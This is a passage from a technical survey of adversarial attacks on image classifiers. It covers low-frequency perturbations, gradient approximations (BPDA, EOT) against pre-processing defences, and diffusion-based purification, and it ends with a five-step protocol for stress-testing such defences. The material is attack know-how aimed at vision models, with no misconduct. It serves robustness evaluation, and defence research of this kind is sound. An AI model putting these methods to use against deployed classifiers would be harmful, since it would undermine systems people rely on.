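A network that ignored the high band completely would resist a clean high-band swap, but *Low Frequency Adversarial Perturbation* (Guo, Frank and Weinberger, 2018) shows that an attacker would still have many low-frequency perturbations to try. The paper's method builds the perturbation from only the lowest-frequency cosine waves, and the attack adjusts their strengths.

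A white-box attack on 224-pixel ImageNet photographs projects the gradient onto low-frequency cosine waves at each step. The smallest block of cosine coefficients that still gave complete success was 28 by 28 per colour channel. The highest-frequency wave in that block makes just under 14 cycles along a row, which is HIT's cutoff. The table converts the published results into cycles and pixel levels.

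| Highest frequency along a row | Adjustable numbers | Success | Typical change (RMS) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 150,528 | 100% | 1.3 levels |
| 14 cycles | 2,352 | 100% | 2.1 levels |
| 7 cycles | 588 | 95.5% | 3.2 levels |
| 3.5 cycles | 147 | 56.0% | 3.2 levels |

A perfect low-pass filter at 14 cycles would leave the perturbation in the second row intact. Restricting the perturbation to low frequencies requires a somewhat larger change, but 2 levels is still far below the budgets in the hybrid papers. So a network that ignores fine detail blocks high-band replacement but is still vulnerable to low-frequency perturbations. Training a network only on low frequencies doesn't block even high-band replacement, because the network can remain sensitive to high frequencies it never saw in training.

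Restricting changes to low frequencies also helps attackers who can only query the target. The boundary attack starts from an image that the target mislabels and moves it gradually towards the source, checking the label at each step. On an undefended ResNet-50, it needed a median of 4,020 queries to reduce the typical change to 8 levels. With the restriction, the median fell to 1,128, because a random coarse change is more likely to alter the label than a random fine one.

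Guo and colleagues filtered the network's inputs with either JPEG compression at quality 75 or a reduction to 3 bits per colour channel. The ordinary boundary attack made no progress against either filter, while the low-frequency version reached a typical change of about 8 levels after 30,000 queries. The attacker didn't need to know which filter was used, because the filtered system's outputs were enough to guide the search.

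### When the attacker knows the defence

The tests of HIT and LFAA mostly measure how well a defence resists an attack made without that defence in mind. A defence that does well in these tests can still fail completely against an adaptive attacker, who knows the defence and designs the attack around it.

Against a blur, HIT can adapt without any training by using larger circles. A gradient attacker can do better by treating the filter and the classifier as one system. If $P$ is the filter or other pre-processing step, $F$ the classifier and $\mathcal{L}$ the loss, the chain rule gives

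$$\nabla_x \mathcal{L}\big(F(P(x)),\, y\big) = J_P^{\top}\, \nabla_z \mathcal{L}\big(F(z),\, y\big)\Big|_{z = P(x)},$$

where $J_P$ describes how the filter's output changes with its input. For a Gaussian blur, multiplying by $J_P^{\top}$ just blurs the gradient, apart from effects at the borders. As in MFI, this acts as a low-pass filter, so the defence itself directs the attack towards the low frequencies that get through.

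Some defences have no usable gradient. JPEG's rounding step, for example, has a slope of zero almost everywhere. Attackers then use backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), which runs the real defence forwards but uses a simpler function when computing the gradient. They usually treat $P$ as if it returned its input unchanged, so $J_P$ becomes the identity. If the defence is random, attackers can average the gradient over several runs, a method called expectation over transformation (EOT).

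*PurSAMERE* (2026) evaluates a defence that cleans images separately against two kinds of attacker, one that knows only the classifier and one that also knows the cleaning process, down to the seed of its random number generator. Any report of a defence's accuracy should make the same distinction. *Trans-defense* (2025), which combines pixel and frequency information to remove adversarial noise, reports that accuracy under four gradient attacks is close to accuracy on clean images. This is evidence that the defence withstands an adaptive attacker only if the gradients also passed through the denoiser.

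*Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) finds that BPDA remains effective against averaging filters, Gaussian blurs and JPEG, which change an ordinary image so little that the identity function approximates them well. BPDA is much less effective against defences that rebuild the image with a diffusion model, because those alter even clean images substantially. Such a defence may therefore look strong only because it was tested with an attack that doesn't suit it.

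### Rebuilding the high band with a diffusion model

Diffusion purification requires the most computation of the defences here because it runs a large diffusion model on every input. It adds random noise to the image to mask the perturbation, then uses the model to remove the noise. The noise must be strong enough to mask the perturbation without destroying detail that the classifier needs.

Huang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *MANI-Pure*, adjust this process by frequency. They find that common attacks mostly change high frequencies where the image is faint. Their method divides the image's spectrum into bands, gives bands with low average amplitude $M_i$ a larger weight, $1/(M_i^{\gamma} + \epsilon_0)$, and uses the weights to decide where to add more noise. As the diffusion model rebuilds the image, an earlier technique, FreqPure, keeps the input's low-frequency amplitudes, holds the low-frequency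 phases close to the input's, and takes the high-frequency amplitudes from the generated image.

The cleaned picture is thus a kind of hybrid, with the low band of the suspect image and a high band supplied by a generator. Like the attacker, the defender replaces the high band, and this removes the detail the attacker put there.

Huang and colleagues used CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with text, as the classifier to protect. The table gives accuracy with L-infinity budgets of 8 on CIFAR-10 and 4 on ImageNet.

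| Test | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| No defence, unaltered images | 94.7% | 74.9% |
| No defence, AutoAttack | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| MANI-Pure, unaltered images | 94.1% | 73.1% |
| MANI-Pure, AutoAttack | 92.2% | 68.9% |
| MANI-Pure, BPDA with EOT | 88.7% | 67.3% |

These figures probably overstate robustness against an attacker who knows the defence. The BPDA attack ran for only 10 steps with 10 random samples per gradient, and BPDA is poorly suited to diffusion models. Huang and colleagues also used the standard version of AutoAttack rather than its version for randomised defences. Their 10-step gradient attack looks weak even without a defence. Under an L2 limit, it left the unprotected CIFAR-10 classifier with 55.9% accuracy, while AutoAttack reduced its accuracy to 0%.

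*NADD* (Nguyen and Ta, 2026) claims a record for a diffusion defence that uses more noise, with 44.23% accuracy on ImageNet under AutoAttack at the same budget of 4. That is about 25 points below MANI-Pure's figure. Differences in classifiers and evaluation settings may explain much of the gap, so comparing the two numbers doesn't show which defence is better.

Low-frequency attacks are the more serious problem. Wesego and Rooshenas (2026) report in *TARO* that an earlier evaluation, DiffBreak, made standard diffusion purification fail badly by using low-frequency changes chosen to be hard for people to notice. MANI-Pure may be especially vulnerable to such changes because it is designed to preserve the input's low frequencies. Huang and colleagues' tests don't include an attack restricted to low frequencies.

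TARO combines the diffusion model's estimates at several noise levels. Estimates at higher noise levels supply coarse structure with less of the perturbation, and those at lower levels restore detail. Wesego and Rooshenas report better accuracy than earlier diffusion defences under adaptive L-infinity attacks, but find L2 attacks harder to resist because these can spread a smoother change over the image. They also warn that testing with an attack that skips part of the defence's calculation when computing gradients can make the defence look much more robust than it is.

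### Testing a defence against hybrids

The diffusion tests use perturbation budgets of 4 and 8, while the hybrid papers use 16 and 25.5, so the published accuracies don't indicate how well these defences would work against HIT or LFAA. FreqPure would probably remove fine circles, which lie in the band it replaces. Large circles near the cutoff might survive, as they did under the 17 by 17 blur.

A tester can find out with a series of increasingly informed attacks, all at the same budget:

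1. Run HIT and LFAA with their default settings, and measure accuracy on unaltered images that pass through the same defence.
2. Vary HIT's tile size, blur width and pattern, choosing the best combination on one set of images and reporting its success on another.
3. Retrain LFAA's generator with the defence inside the training loop, so that the loss depends on $F(P(x^{\text{adv}}))$ instead of $F(x^{\text{adv}})$.
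4. Attack the whole system with its own gradients, averaging over random runs if necessary, once with all frequencies allowed and once with only those below the cutoff.
5. Run a query-based attack with the same low-frequency restriction.

The last attack, which is query-based and sees only labels, also checks the fourth, which is white-box. An attacker with full access should do at least as well as one who sees only labels, so if the query-based attack succeeds more often, the gradients are misleading and the white-box result overstates the defence's strength. Another check is to raise the budget until the attacker may change every pixel enough to turn the photograph plain grey. Accuracy should then fall to chance. If it doesn't, the attack is failing for reasons unrelated to the network's robustness.
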